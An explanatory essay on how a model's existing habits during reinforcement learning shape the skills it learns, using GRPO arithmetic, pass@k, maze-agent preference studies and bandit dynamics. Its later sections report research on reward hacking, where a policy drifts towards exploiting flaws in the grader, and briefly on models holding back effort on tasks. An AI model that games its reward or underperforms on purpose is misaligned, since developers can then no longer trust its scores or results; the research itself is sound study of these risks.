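# How a Model's Dispositions During Training Shape Which Skills It Acquires

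## How a model trained by trial and error produces its own lessons

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards those that scored well. Developers of large language models use it to turn a text predictor into a system that can solve mathematics problems or repair software. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group, traces the current wave of such training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

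In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, whereas in most machine learning a person or another machine supplies them. What the model is inclined to try therefore affects what it can learn. The extent of this influence is less clear. Two copies of one network, given the same tasks and scoring, might end up with different skills because they began with different habits, or the difference might disappear after enough training.

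### One bug, eight attempts

A coding model might have to fix a function that counts the days between two dates but returns one too few whenever the span includes 29 February. The model might debug carefully by reproducing the failure, printing the intermediate values, tracing the wrong one to the line that produced it, and correcting that line. Or it might guess, changing something that looks suspicious, running the tests, and changing something else if they fail.

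The model's policy is the probability it gives each possible action in each situation. Suppose this policy leads it to guess three-quarters of the time and debug carefully the rest. A language model's actions are strictly small pieces of text called tokens, and guessing is a pattern across thousands of them, but the simpler description is good enough here. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first look at the code to the final edit.

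Each rollout then gets a reward, a number that records how well it went. Code is usually checked with a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a "pass" when the program solves all the hidden tests. Training on rewards of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term for training in which the model gets a fixed reward if a checking function confirms its answer and zero otherwise.

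A raw reward does not reveal whether an attempt was good for this model on this problem. Most algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than the model's average attempt at the same task. Some estimate that average with a second network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came in with the DeepSeekMath model, does without one. The model makes a whole group of attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the advantage of attempt *i* in a group of *G* as

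$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the date bug, six by guessing and two by careful debugging, and that both careful attempts and one guess pass the tests. The average reward is 3/8, and the advantages come out as follows.

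| Attempts | Tests | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 careful | pass | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 guess | pass | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 guesses | fail | 0 | −0.77 |

The algorithm now changes the network's weights to make the three passing attempts more likely and the five failing ones less likely. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the group. If only one had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, about twice the value in the table, because dividing by the spread makes advantages larger when nearly all attempts get the same reward. Lambert treats this as a useful bias, since a lone success on a hard problem may be especially worth learning from.

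The lucky guess receives the same reward as the careful repairs. GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the update strengthens the whole way of working in that attempt, not just the step that fixed the bug. It reinforces reproducing the failure and any pointless detours in a careful attempt, and guessing in the lucky one.

None of the eight attempts searched the project's history for the change that introduced the bug, as a programmer might have, so that approach has no row in the table and no score. The range of actions a model tries during training, whatever causes it to try them, is called exploration. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) separates the exploration of actions, meaning what a model does, from the exploration of motivations, meaning why it does it. The reward only partly determines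 either. In code generation, as Riché and colleagues point out, a clean solution and a brittle one that merely gets past the tests can earn identical rewards.

### Usual performance and best performance

A model that mostly guesses may fix few bugs at the first attempt and many more if it gets a hundred. The standard measure of this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early code-writing model. They drew *n* = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number *c* that passed the tests, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

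$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts, out of the *n*, that contain no success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a problem on which 50 of 200 attempts pass: pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94. (That second figure matches the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰. The formula itself gives nearly 0.95, a small instance of the bias for which Chen and colleagues reject the shortcut.)

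Pass@1 reflects what a model usually does, while pass@k for a large *k* comes closer to measuring what it can do at all, including by lucky guesses. One can change without the other. If training made the date-bug model debug carefully nine times in ten instead of one in four, pass@1 would probably rise a lot, but pass@100 might hardly change, because a hundred attempts by the old model already included about 25 careful ones.

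### Whose attempts the model learns from

In supervised learning, an experienced engineer or a stronger model would fix the date bug and record every step, and the training algorithm would push the model to reproduce that record. The model's own habits would affect only the size of each correction, not what the record contains. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a student model imitating a teacher moves towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to produce that token itself. A model that habitually guesses would therefore get its largest corrections where the engineer stops to reproduce the failure. Under RL, the same model gets no correction towards that step, because it never took it.

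In on-policy learning, a model learns from attempts made by its current version, while off-policy learning uses attempts from any other source. Each has a drawback, which Thinking Machines illustrate with chess. On-policy RL is like playing without a coach. The player gets feedback on their own play, but only once per game, and it doesn't show which move lost. Off-policy imitation is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. A student that has only watched can make an early mistake the teacher never makes, then move further and further from any position it has seen.

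"On-policy" means that the model being trained made the attempt, but it doesn't specify how detailed the scoring is. In the method the post is named after, the student writes the attempt and a teacher model grades every token. This makes the feedback as dense as in imitation, but the student's habits still determine which situations are graded.

Actual training runs depart slightly from the definition. Lambert says it is common to take one to four update steps on a batch of attempts before drawing new ones, so the later steps use attempts from a slightly older model. The algorithm corrects for the mismatch and limits how far a single batch can move the policy. Habits change little over a few steps, so this hardly affects the argument. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* says that some developers also mix a small share of supervised examples into the RL stage to keep it stable. This departure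 matters more because those examples can contain things the model would not have tried.

### The argument in four premises

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in one way and not another across a range of situations. The claim that a model's dispositions during training shape its skills then rests on four premises:

1. An on-policy learner learns only from what it tries.
2. What it tries depends on dispositions it already has.
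3. Reinforcement strengthens what the model both tries and gets rewarded for, so early dispositions feed on themselves.
4. The skills at the end of training therefore depend on the starting dispositions, beyond what the reward and the size of the network settle.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but "only" needs some care because all of a network's behaviour depends on shared weights. An update that makes one attempt more likely can also change the probability of things the model did not do. Practice at tracing a wrong date might well improve its tracing of a wrong price. But the learner gets no score for an approach it has not tried. Riché and colleagues make the same point about the reward function, which evaluates only the parts of the space of policies that exploration reaches.

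The dispositions in premise 2 come from the pre-RL checkpoint, the saved model from which a run of reinforcement learning (RL) starts. That model has already been trained extensively. Lambert's online *RLHF Book Full Text* reports that DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR popular, took 147,000 GPU hours of RL, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training its base model, and that RL's share has been growing since. The book also defends an "elicitation" view, on which the base model determines most of what the final model can become and later training draws it out. What a model tries also depends on the choice of tasks, the wording of the prompt and the amount of randomness in sampling, all of which developers control.

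The loop in Premise 3 does not always favour the more common habit. In the table above, careful debugging was the minority approach, but the update reinforced it because it passed every time. For guessing to reinforce itself, it has to score better than careful debugging in the same group. This could easily happen early in training, when the model is still bad at careful debugging. Suppose seven of eight attempts are guesses, four of which pass, and the one careful attempt fails. Each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1, so guessing gains 1 in total and careful debugging loses 1. The next group is then slightly less likely to contain a careful attempt, so the model gets less practice at debugging and stays bad at it, while its guesses improve. Careful debugging might have worked much better in the end, but the update is based only on how attempts score now, not on how good an approach could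 become with practice.

Even if premises 1 to 3 all hold, premise 4 could be false. Early habits might reinforce themselves for a while and then fade once the tasks get hard enough that guessing no longer earns reward. Testing this requires comparing models that have the same network size, tasks, reward and length of training, and differ only in their starting dispositions. That is hard to arrange because a model that rarely debugs carefully is often also bad at it, so a difference in starting ability can be mistaken for a difference in inclination.

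### A weak reading and a strong one

Premise 4 can mean two things. On the weak reading, dispositions change how fast and in what order a model acquires skills, but models with different habits end up with the same skills after enough training. On the strong reading, dispositions change which skills a model ever learns.

The same starting point can lead to either outcome. Suppose one copy of the coding model debugs carefully in 40% of its attempts and another in 2%, and each trains on 10,000 groups of eight attempts. At the outset, about 98% of the first copy's groups contain at least one careful attempt, against about 15% of the second's. If the rates held steady, the first copy would make 32,000 careful attempts over the run and the second 1,600. Those 1,600 may still be enough. If even a modest share of them earn reward, careful debugging will become more common and the second copy will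 catch up late, as in the weak reading. If instead the clumsy early attempts fail and the second copy's rate drops to one in 10,000 within the first few hundred groups, the rest of the run will contain only about eight careful attempts, leaving training almost nothing to reinforce.

A policy of this kind seldom gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so a defender of the weak reading can nearly always reply that a longer run would have let the model catch up. The strong reading is therefore more useful as the practical claim that the skill does not appear in any run short enough for a developer to pay for. The two readings also call for different remedies. If the model has merely fallen behind, the developer can keep training it in the same way. But if it has stopped trying what it needs to learn, more of the same training will not help much, and the developer has to change what the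 model tries.

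## What it means for a model to have a disposition

According to Premise 2, what a model tries depends on dispositions it already has. A disposition must be something the model brings to new situations, because the premise would be empty if a disposition were only a record of what the model has tried so far.

Fragility is the usual example of a disposition in philosophy. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), dispositions typically exist whether or not anything brings them out. The same is true of a model's stable tendencies. The coding model with the date bug has a disposition to guess if it would guess on most bugs of many kinds, including bugs nobody has shown it.

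A preference is a disposition to choose between options consistently enough that the choices rank them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use the word in nearly this sense, which lets them leave aside whether models are conscious or feel pleasure. They gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and had each model carry out the one it picked. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

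A motivation is an internal feature that helps cause a model's choices and carries over from one situation to another. Identical choices can have different causes. Suppose two copies of the coding model both guess three-quarters of the time. The first has a feature that favours whatever gets the tests to pass soonest. The second has absorbed a habit from training text in which programmers jump straight to an edit. On a project whose tests take an hour to run, the first copy would probably guess less often, while the second would guess as often as before.

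A skill is the ability to succeed at a kind of task when the model tries to. Philosophers have long discussed a similar analysis, on which someone has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a problem for it, since she tried, failed and still has the ability. For a model it is therefore better to treat skill as a success rate over many attempts, counting only attempts that use the method in question. In the eight attempts at the date bug, careful debugging passed two times out of two and guessing one time out of six, so the overall pass rate splits up like this:

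$$\frac{3}{8} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{6}$$

In each product, the share of attempts that use a method reflects the model's disposition, and the rate at which the method works reflects its skill, though two attempts are far too few to measure a skill. A single pass rate combines disposition and skill.

The reward lies outside the model, and the same reward can produce different dispositions. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It reliably went to the gem. The training reward was equally compatible with going to yellow things and going to lines, but this agent had learned to follow colour. Researchers call such cases goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a model competently pursues an unintended goal outside its training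 conditions.

### A test for consistent choices

To check whether choices are consistent enough to count as a preference, give each option a score *s* and suppose that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. A model that picked A over B, B over C and C over A would fail the test, because A can't score higher than B, and B higher than C, if C also scores higher than A. Elo chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

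The test gets harder to pass as the number of options grows. Twenty-four options make 276 pairs, so the formula has to account for 276 probabilities with only 24 scores. A researcher can fit the scores on some of the pairs and check whether they predict the others.

### Agents that choose between objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on agents whose entire training history they controlled. Each agent was a small network that took an image of an 8-by-8 maze as input and moved one square at a time. The reward was +1 for reaching a goal object and -0.1 for every other step. The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), and they trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent for a second stage, one copy on each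 of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents in total, 96 of which had two stages of training. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

For the test, they put two objects in each maze, drawn from a set of 24 that included a new colour and two new shapes. This made 276 test environments, and they ran every agent 100 times in each. The agents had only had one goal at a time in training, so nothing had required them to choose consistently between two. Even so, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half by chance. This figure comes from a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. It also excludes pairs where the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points, which are the hardest to predict.

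Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature to see how much each agent valued that feature, such as red or a cross shape. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Values from the first stage also persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward for 3 million steps.

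An agent's existing values also inhibited new ones. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of two goals could change the final values considerably if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference if they didn't.

The training curves suggest why. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but it didn't drop in some runs where the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. An agent that already heads for red things will collect the reward for reaching a red cross, so training has little to correct. This is a small-scale case of the loop in premise 3, because the agent's old disposition leads it to reward that might otherwise have built a new one.

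### Predicting preferences from training history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young propose a method called latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on, by simulating how a handful of hidden quantities would change during training. The simulated agent has ten numbers, *w*, in place of the 4.8 million weights of the real network. Ten is also the number of features, four colours and six shapes. The value of an object is

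$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where φ is a list of ones and zeros recording which features the object has. The matrix *S* sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others. An object's value then plays the part of its score in the choice formula, with "reach neither object" as a further option whose value is zero.

For each training stage, the method adjusts *w* in small steps that raise the probability of reaching the goal. A term weighted by τ rewards some randomness, so the simulated agent never becomes perfectly reliable. The second stage starts from the *w* that the first stage produced. With no unrewarded object in the maze, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, and the result of a full stage is

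$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^{2}}\, S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the shortfall, or how far the goal's current value is below its target. In a simplified case, all features gain value equally fast with no spillover, every value starts at zero, and the target is 1. Each stage then divides the shortfall equally between the goal's colour and its shape.

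| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Blue and diamond keep their values in the second row because training on a red cross doesn't update them. In the third row, red already supplies half the target when the second stage begins, so the cross gains only 0.25. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of cross and diamond. Brown and Young note that this resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which a signal that already predicts food blocks an animal from learning about a second one.

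The full version has 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share. Again leaving out near-ties, it predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71% of pairs, compared with 77.28% for a version that considered only the last stage of training. On a measure that ignores runs ending at neither object, the figures were 79.03% and 71.69%. Brown and Young's main measure is the divergence between predicted and actual choice frequencies, where lower is better. The method scored 0.151, random prediction 0.368, and scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices 0.092. Using training history alone, the method therefore achieved nearly four-fifths of the improvement over random prediction that came from fitting to an agent's own choices. It also did well on two-stage agents after being fitted only to single-stage ones. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, almost the same as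 the full version, so the order effects are real but small overall.

These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history. The importance of shape may not generalise, since the agent in *Colour versus Shape* followed colour. Brown and Young also mention evidence that much longer training might weaken the influence of early values, which would favour the weak reading of premise 4. The experiment also measured what agents pursue rather than what they can do. Every stage required the same skill, navigating a maze, so the persistence of values is not yet evidence that dispositions change which skills a model acquires.

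### Whether "preference" only renames a probability

A sceptic could object that a policy already gives every action a probability, so if we know a model picks A 80% of the time, saying it prefers A adds no information.

Some definitions of a disposition are open to the complaint that they only redescribe behavior. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) defines a model's preference for a harmful action over refusal as the probability that it chooses the action, averaged over different wordings of the prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that the scores a language model assigns to the options on a menu, before it converts them into probabilities, can be read as an economist's utilities. For a single menu, this reading always fits, because some difference in scores will reproduce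 any split between two options. A difference of about 1.39, for example, reproduces an 80–20 split.

The best reply to the sceptic is that fitted scores can fail when tested across many menus. Brown and Young's scores predicted choices between pairs that were not used in the fitting, and most of the predictions were right. The same holds for language models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that circular choices become rarer as models grow more capable, and Wang and colleagues found the same when models had to perform the tasks they chose. A bare list of probabilities would predict neither the held-out choices nor the decline in circular ones.

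A model's choices reflect its preferences only to the extent that they stay the same when the options are relabeled or reordered. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models often weighted identical investment portfolios differently when the labels or positions changed. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several models and had to remove them statistically.

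The reply also depends on how much the new situations differ from the old ones. A held-out pair is new, but the form of the question is the same. Zhou and Ackerman made a bigger change. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better when asked directly for effort, winning 76.8% of comparisons. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that preferences fitted to questionnaire-style choices did not carry over cleanly to the last round of strategic games, most consistently for the model's preference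 about its own payoff.

These models had preferences that did not motivate their work on the task. Some psychologists doubt that motivation causes behaviour even in people. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* argues that underlying mental processes determine behaviour and give rise to what we call high-level motivation. In a neural network, researchers can at least look for such processes. Brown and Young credit *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) with finding "motivational circuits" in an agent that had learned to reach cheese in a maze.

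Premise 2 requires only a stable tendency that affects what the model tries during training, whether or not that tendency counts as motivation. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Choosing and refusing matter most for exploration. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a model will debug carefully would do better to count how often it uses each method in rollouts than to ask which method it prefers.

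### Hard cases

A maze agent might never take a short cut because the door to it looks exactly like the wall. The agent has a disposition to go the long way round, but this is not evidence that it prefers that route, since it cannot tell that there is another. Repainting the door would help show whether it does. Brown and Young's results may include a real case of this. Their maze walls were black, and black was the feature that agents valued least, which may partly reflect how hard it is to tell a black object from a wall. The consistency test cannot detect this problem, because an agent that overlooks black objects will very consistently choose other objects instead.

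A model might instead debug carefully in only 2% of its attempts because it barely knows how. It then has both a disposition against the method and very little skill at it. To measure the skill, a developer has to get the model to try, perhaps by instructing it to reproduce the failure first, and count successes among those attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of a task only if its chance of success stays above a set margin, which rules out lucky guesses. After 128 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 3/128, or about 2.3%. Over 80,000 attempts, a model with that rate would succeed nearly 1,900 times if it debugged carefully every time, but fewer than 40 times if it did so 2% of the time. These definitions don't settle whether the disposition caused the lack of skill or the reverse, and in an on-policy learner each can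 keep the other low.

A model that refuses a task it could do has the skill, because it would succeed if it tried. The philosopher Keith Lehrer's best-known example challenges this view. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so in the everyday sense he is unable to take one. For a model, it is more useful to say that the skill is there but a disposition blocks it, much as a glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile though it would survive a blow. A different prompt might then reveal the skill without any practice. Models can also hold back without refusing. When Zhou and Ackerman attached a harmful consequence to winning and discarded outright refusals, judges preferred the resulting work to work with no such consequence in only 40.5% of comparisons. During reinforcement learning, however, having the skill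 does not help a model that always refuses, because its refusals are scored but contain no attempt at the task for the update to strengthen.

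## Why a model learns most about what it already tends to do

Premise 3 is that early dispositions reinforce themselves. So far the evidence has been a few groups of eight attempts at one bug, but a simple mathematical model shows when the premise holds. Suppose the coding model chooses from a fixed set of methods, such as guessing, careful debugging and searching the project's history, and each choice counts as one action. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and can learn about each one only by playing it.

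### Probability times advantage

Each action *i* has an adjustable number θ, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

With only two actions, this reduces to the logistic formula for choosing between two options. If action *i* earns an average reward of *r*ᵢ, the policy as a whole earns

$$\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

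Policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move each logit in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on this overall average. Raising one logit makes its action more likely at the expense of all the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial \theta_i} = -p_i p_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

Multiplying each of these changes by the reward of the action concerned, and adding them up, gives

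$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

An action's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The advantage reflects how well the action currently works, while the probability determines how often the model takes it, and so how many attempts carry any information about it.

Training can reinforce a common method faster than a rarer one that works better. Suppose the model guesses in 60% of its attempts, and half of those pass. It searches the project's history in 5%, and 90% of those pass. The other 35% of attempts fail. The average reward is then 0.345. The logit for guessing rises at a rate of 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.345), or 0.093, and the logit for searching the history rises at 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.345), or 0.028. The logit for guessing therefore rises more than three times as fast, even though guessing has little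 more than half the pass rate.

### Two methods that work equally well

Now suppose that two methods earn the same reward and nothing earns more. Pass-or-fail grading makes such ties common. The softmax formula makes the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities equal to the difference between their logits, so the ratio changes like this:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = p_1(r_{\max}-\bar r) - p_2(r_{\max}-\bar r) = (p_1-p_2)(r_{\max}-\bar r)$$

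The second bracket is positive as long as the model sometimes does something worse. If the first method starts out more likely, the first bracket is also positive, so that method's lead grows and can never reverse.

For example, the model might debug carefully in 30% of its attempts, search the history in 10%, and guess in the other 60%. The first two methods always pass, and guessing always fails. By the time guessing has fallen to 5%, careful debugging has risen to 87%, but searching the history has dropped to 8% even though it always passes. Careful debugging was three times as common as searching the history at the start, and is now about eleven times as common.

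Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a general version, which they go on to illustrate with small language models. Their model is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, each a complete way of behaving, and training changes only the weights. Proposition 2.1 assumes continuous gradient ascent and rewards that are not all equal, and it has two parts:

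- Concentration: the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward shrinks to zero.
- Amplification: if two policies both earn the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's strictly increases.

To analyze amplification, Barzdukas and colleagues replace the logits θ with *v* = *e*^(−θ), which is large for unlikely policies and small for likely ones. The difference in *v* between two tied policies stays constant throughout training. If that difference is *c*, the ratio of their weights is 1 + *c*/*v*₁, which grows as *v*₁ falls.

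They leave open whether the likelier policy ends up with all the weight, but in this model it does. The changes in the logits always add up to zero, so the product of all the *v*'s stays constant. Concentration sends the *v* of every worse policy to infinity, so the *v* of at least one of the best policies must shrink to zero. Because the differences between the best policies' *v*'s are fixed, only the policy that started with the most weight can have a *v* that shrinks to zero. Mei, Zhong and colleagues had already reached this conclusion in a different way in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023), where they describe the update as "self-reinforcing".

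### What sampling changes

The equations so far use exact probabilities and average rewards, as if the model made infinitely many attempts before each update. An actual run might use groups of 16 attempts. An action with a probability of 0.01 is absent from about 85% of such groups (0.99¹⁶). When the action is absent, its logit does not move, and its probability changes only because the other logits do.

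Chance therefore matters most for rare actions and early in training. In a 2026 post, the research group Geodesic explored this with small simulations of a policy that has three actions. They used the GRPO update without dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. In one simulation, two actions tied for the highest reward and started with equal probabilities. The exact gradient would keep them equal, because neither has a lead to amplify. In the sampled runs, whichever action came up more often in the first few groups gained a lead, and later updates tended to enlarge it. Smaller groups and larger steps made the final policies vary more between runs.

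Premise 4 needs qualifying, because two runs from the same checkpoint, and so with the same dispositions, can end with different habits. When this happens, the starting dispositions made some habits more likely, but chance early in training determined which ones formed in each run.

Geodesic also model a choice between honest work and a reward hack, which scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the task. Honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks, because the model can't do the rest, while the hack always succeeds. A third action always fails. If the policy starts out equally likely to work honestly or hack, following the exact gradient leads it to the hack. If hacking starts out rare enough, the policy learns honest work first, despite its lower reward.

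A model learns most about what it already tends to do because each behaviour's logit changes at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.8, hacking earns 1 and failure earns 0, and the model starts with 16% honest work, 4% hacking and 80% failure. The average reward is 0.168, so the logit for honest work rises at 0.16 × 0.632, or 0.101, and the logit for hacking at 0.04 × 0.832, or 0.033. Honest work gains about three times as fast because the model does it four times as often. Once the failures have gone and the model is at 95% honest work and 5% hacking, the average reward is 0.81, so honest work has a negative advantage. From then on the policy moves towards the hack, slowly at first because the hack is rare.

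Geodesic found that favourable starts were less reliable with sampling. For a given number of updates, some starts led to honest work under the exact gradient but to the hack in a fraction of the sampled runs, because the model happened to try the hack early. The same mechanism can therefore entrench either a good habit or a bad one, depending on what the model samples in the first groups.

### When a method improves with practice

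In all these models each action has a fixed reward. A skill is different, because a method that the model uses badly today may work well after a few hundred tries. Suppose the coding model's habitual method succeeds half the time, and a new method succeeds with probability

$$q(n) = 0.9 - 0.7\,e^{-n/200}$$

after *n* tries. The new method starts at 20%, matches the old one after about 112 tries and approaches 90%. The model makes 16 attempts per update and the step size is 0.1, meaning that each logit moves by a tenth of its probability times its advantage. If *p* is the probability of the new method, its logit changes by 0.1 × *p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − 0.5) in each update, and the logit of the old method changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Meanwhile *n* grows by 16*p*.

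Two copies of the model differ only in how often they use the new method at the start. They have the same reward, capacity to learn and initial success rate when using the method.

| | Starts at 0.30 | Starts at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| New method works as well as the old one | update 25 | update 400 |
| New method becomes the likelier one | update 115 | update 1,780 |
| Tries of the new method by update 500 | 5,900 | 140 |
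| Success rate of the new method at update 500 | 90% | 55% |
| Share of attempts that use it at update 500 | 96% | 1.7% |
| Overall pass rate at update 500 | 88% | 50% |

The figures are rounded and based on the average number of tries. If the developer runs 500 updates, only the first copy acquires the skill. By then, the second copy's new method is already slightly better than its old one, but its overall pass rate has hardly changed, so a developer watching only the pass rate might reasonably conclude that the model had stopped learning.

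The second copy's starting probability is 15 times lower, and it takes about 15 times as long to switch. A rare method gets less practice, and its logit also moves more slowly for any given level of success. But the low starting probability also slows the damage from early failures. The second copy's probability never drops below about 1.7%, and at around update 2,170 it reaches the state that the first copy was in at update 500. With these numbers, the second copy would learn the skill later, given more training of the same kind.

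The gap between the two copies is wider for harder skills. If the new method needs ten times as much practice, with 2,000 in place of 200 in the formula, early failures lower its probability for longer. In the first copy, the probability falls from 30% to about 8% before recovering, and the new method becomes as good as the old one after nearly 600 updates. In the second copy, the probability falls to about 0.3%, and the new method takes around 14,000 updates to match the old one. The second copy now needs about 25 times as many updates as the first, up from 15 or 16 times. Sampling would make both histories less predictable, especially the second, since at a probability of 2% about 72% of the groups contain no attempt with the new method.

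### The hot stove effect

A learner can also abandon a good method because of early bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, studied this in people and organisations and named it the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one (*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*). A learner that repeats what has worked will drop an option that starts badly, so it gets no further experience that could correct the mistake. When an option starts well by luck, the learner keeps choosing it and soon discovers its true value. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even in a learner with no dislike of risk.

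A softmax policy never completely abandons an action, so the original argument does not quite apply to it. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a bad impression only leads to fewer samples. In his example, an option has an average reward of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, or once more if it is negative. Its final estimate is the average of all the rewards it has seen. The expected estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate.

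The learner calculates the average correctly, but the result is biased because early luck affects how many more tries the learner makes. After a first average of +1, ten more tries bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. After a first average of −1, one more try brings it up only to −2/3. Good and bad luck are equally common at the start, but bad luck has a larger effect on the final average. Denrell adds that the bias shrinks as the number of samples grows and is larger for options with more variable payoffs. Learners who follow Bayes' rule are right on average, but under the normal distributions he considers, most of them still underestimate the option if a good first impression leads to more sampling.

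Denrell's figures don't transfer directly to a policy gradient learner, which stores logits rather than running averages, but the asymmetry does. A failed attempt makes the learner less likely to try the method again, and so less likely to find out that the method works. Developers control settings that affect how strong this effect is. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) simulates a learner that combines running value estimates with softmax choice, and reports a strong bias against a risky option when the learner gives heavy weight to recent outcomes or strongly favours whatever currently looks best. The scatter in Geodesic's runs with small groups and large steps fits this pattern. Slowing the learner down reduces the bias, but according to Denrell and March, a learner that is slow to reject good options is also slow to reject bad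 ones.

People can in principle find out whether a bad impression is wrong by testing it on purpose. *The road not taken* (2026) argues that they often don't, because they usually want a good outcome more than they want to find out. The plain policy gradient has no term that rewards exploration, though developers can add one.

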